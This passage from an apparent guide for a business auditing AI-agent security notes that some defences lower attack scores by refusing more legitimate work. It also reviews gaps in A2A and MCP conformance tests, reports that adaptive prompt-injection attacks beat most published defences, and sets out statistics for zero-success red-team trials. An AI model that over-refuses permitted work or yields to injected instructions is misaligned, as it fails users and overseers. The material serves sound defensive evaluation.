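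A fourth tool, a2aproject's *A2A Protocol Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK)* for A2A 0.3.0, checks required fields and operations. It also tests whether the features an agent advertises work, including its login methods. An agent counts as "production-ready" in the kit's documentation if it passes every mandatory test, 85% of the tests of advertised features and 75% of the quality tests, which cover areas such as simultaneous requests and unusual characters. An agent could therefore fail a login test and still earn the label. None of the listed test categories covers forged approvals or widened grants.

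These omissions arise because a general-purpose test can't determine who is supposed to have access. A2A requires an authorisation check on every task operation, but as AGNTCY explains, it leaves the rules to whoever builds the agent.

The same difficulty had a worse result in MCP. A proposal for its long-running tasks required servers to check that each caller may access the task requested. According to Mindgard's *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026), the conformance suite excluded this requirement because the check isn't visible in the protocol's messages, and the text published in July omitted the requirement, apparently by accident. A server can therefore conform without making this check.

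The shop doesn't have this problem when it tests its own system, because it knows who should have access. It can create a task from one account, request that task from another and check what the system returns.

### Reading a defence's score

Suppliers also quote attack success rates, but a low rate may only mean that the attacks were weak. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) re-examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and against users who try to make a model break its rules. The original tests of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero, but they generally used a fixed set of attacks or automated methods not adapted to the defence. In the new tests, adaptive attackers, who revised their attempts after seeing the results, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

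Adaptive attacks sometimes succeeded far more often than fixed ones. One defence marks trusted text so that the model pays more attention to it. Fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against this defence as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time. Another defence trains the model on examples of attacks. Fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, and adaptive attacks 96%. In a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while human participants in a competition with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded in all of them.

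The researchers assumed attackers with ample computing power, and gave some of them feedback, such as a filter's confidence score, that a stranger emailing the shop would not normally receive. The 90% figure therefore does not predict how often the shop would lose money. The researchers still see some value in filters, which stop unsophisticated attacks.

All 12 defences also depend on how a model responds to text. Better wording can't get an unapproved payee past a gate that checks payees against an approved list, but an adaptive attacker can look for harmful actions that the gate permits. AgentCap's score of zero came from fixed attacks, so nobody yet knows how well its policies would withstand such a search. Even on GPT-5.4, a newer model, the attacks that Guo and colleagues trained a model to write sometimes worked where standard texts had failed. An auditor should therefore ask whether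 the testers knew how the defence worked and could keep revising their attacks.

The score also depends on what the testers counted. Zhu and Cai want reports to separate the actions an agent attempted, those it completed, those that complied with policy, and those that outside evidence confirmed. The number of attempts shows how much a model relies on the gate, as in the experiment with invalid approvals.

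A defence can improve its attack score by refusing more legitimate work, so the auditor should ask for the attack score, the share of legitimate work refused, and how often a person had to step in. Zhu and Cai also recommend repeated trials. If its errors are independent, an agent that handles 90% of refunds correctly has only a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right, and a demonstration of one successful refund would not reveal this.

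### When no attack succeeds

Suppose the shop stages 20 attacks and none of them works. If each attack has the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that all 20 fail is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which 20 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

The true success rate could therefore be as high as about 14%. (Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.) To bring the limit below 1%, the shop would need 299 attempts without a success.

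Those attempts also have to differ from one another. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* reports 500 repeated attacks and no successes, which by the same formula gives a limit of 0.6%. But repeating a few scenarios against fixed rules mostly tests the same thing. It can reveal an occasional fault, such as one that depends on timing, but it provides little evidence about attacks the testers didn't include.

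Running more trials doesn't help if they use the wrong kind of attack. Thousands of fixed attacks on the defence that marks trusted text would have given a precise estimate of the attack success rate, about 1%, but an adaptive attacker would still have succeeded more than 95% of the time. The shop would learn more by giving a few skilled people the full design and a week to break it.

Once the agents are in service, the log can provide figures that staged tests can't. Zhu and Cai recommend counting how many tasks a deployment attempts, declines, passes to a person, corrects and reverses, and linking test results to the versions of the model and harness that produced them. If the shop replaces the support agent's model, the 299 clean attempts apply only to the old model, and the testers have to start again.
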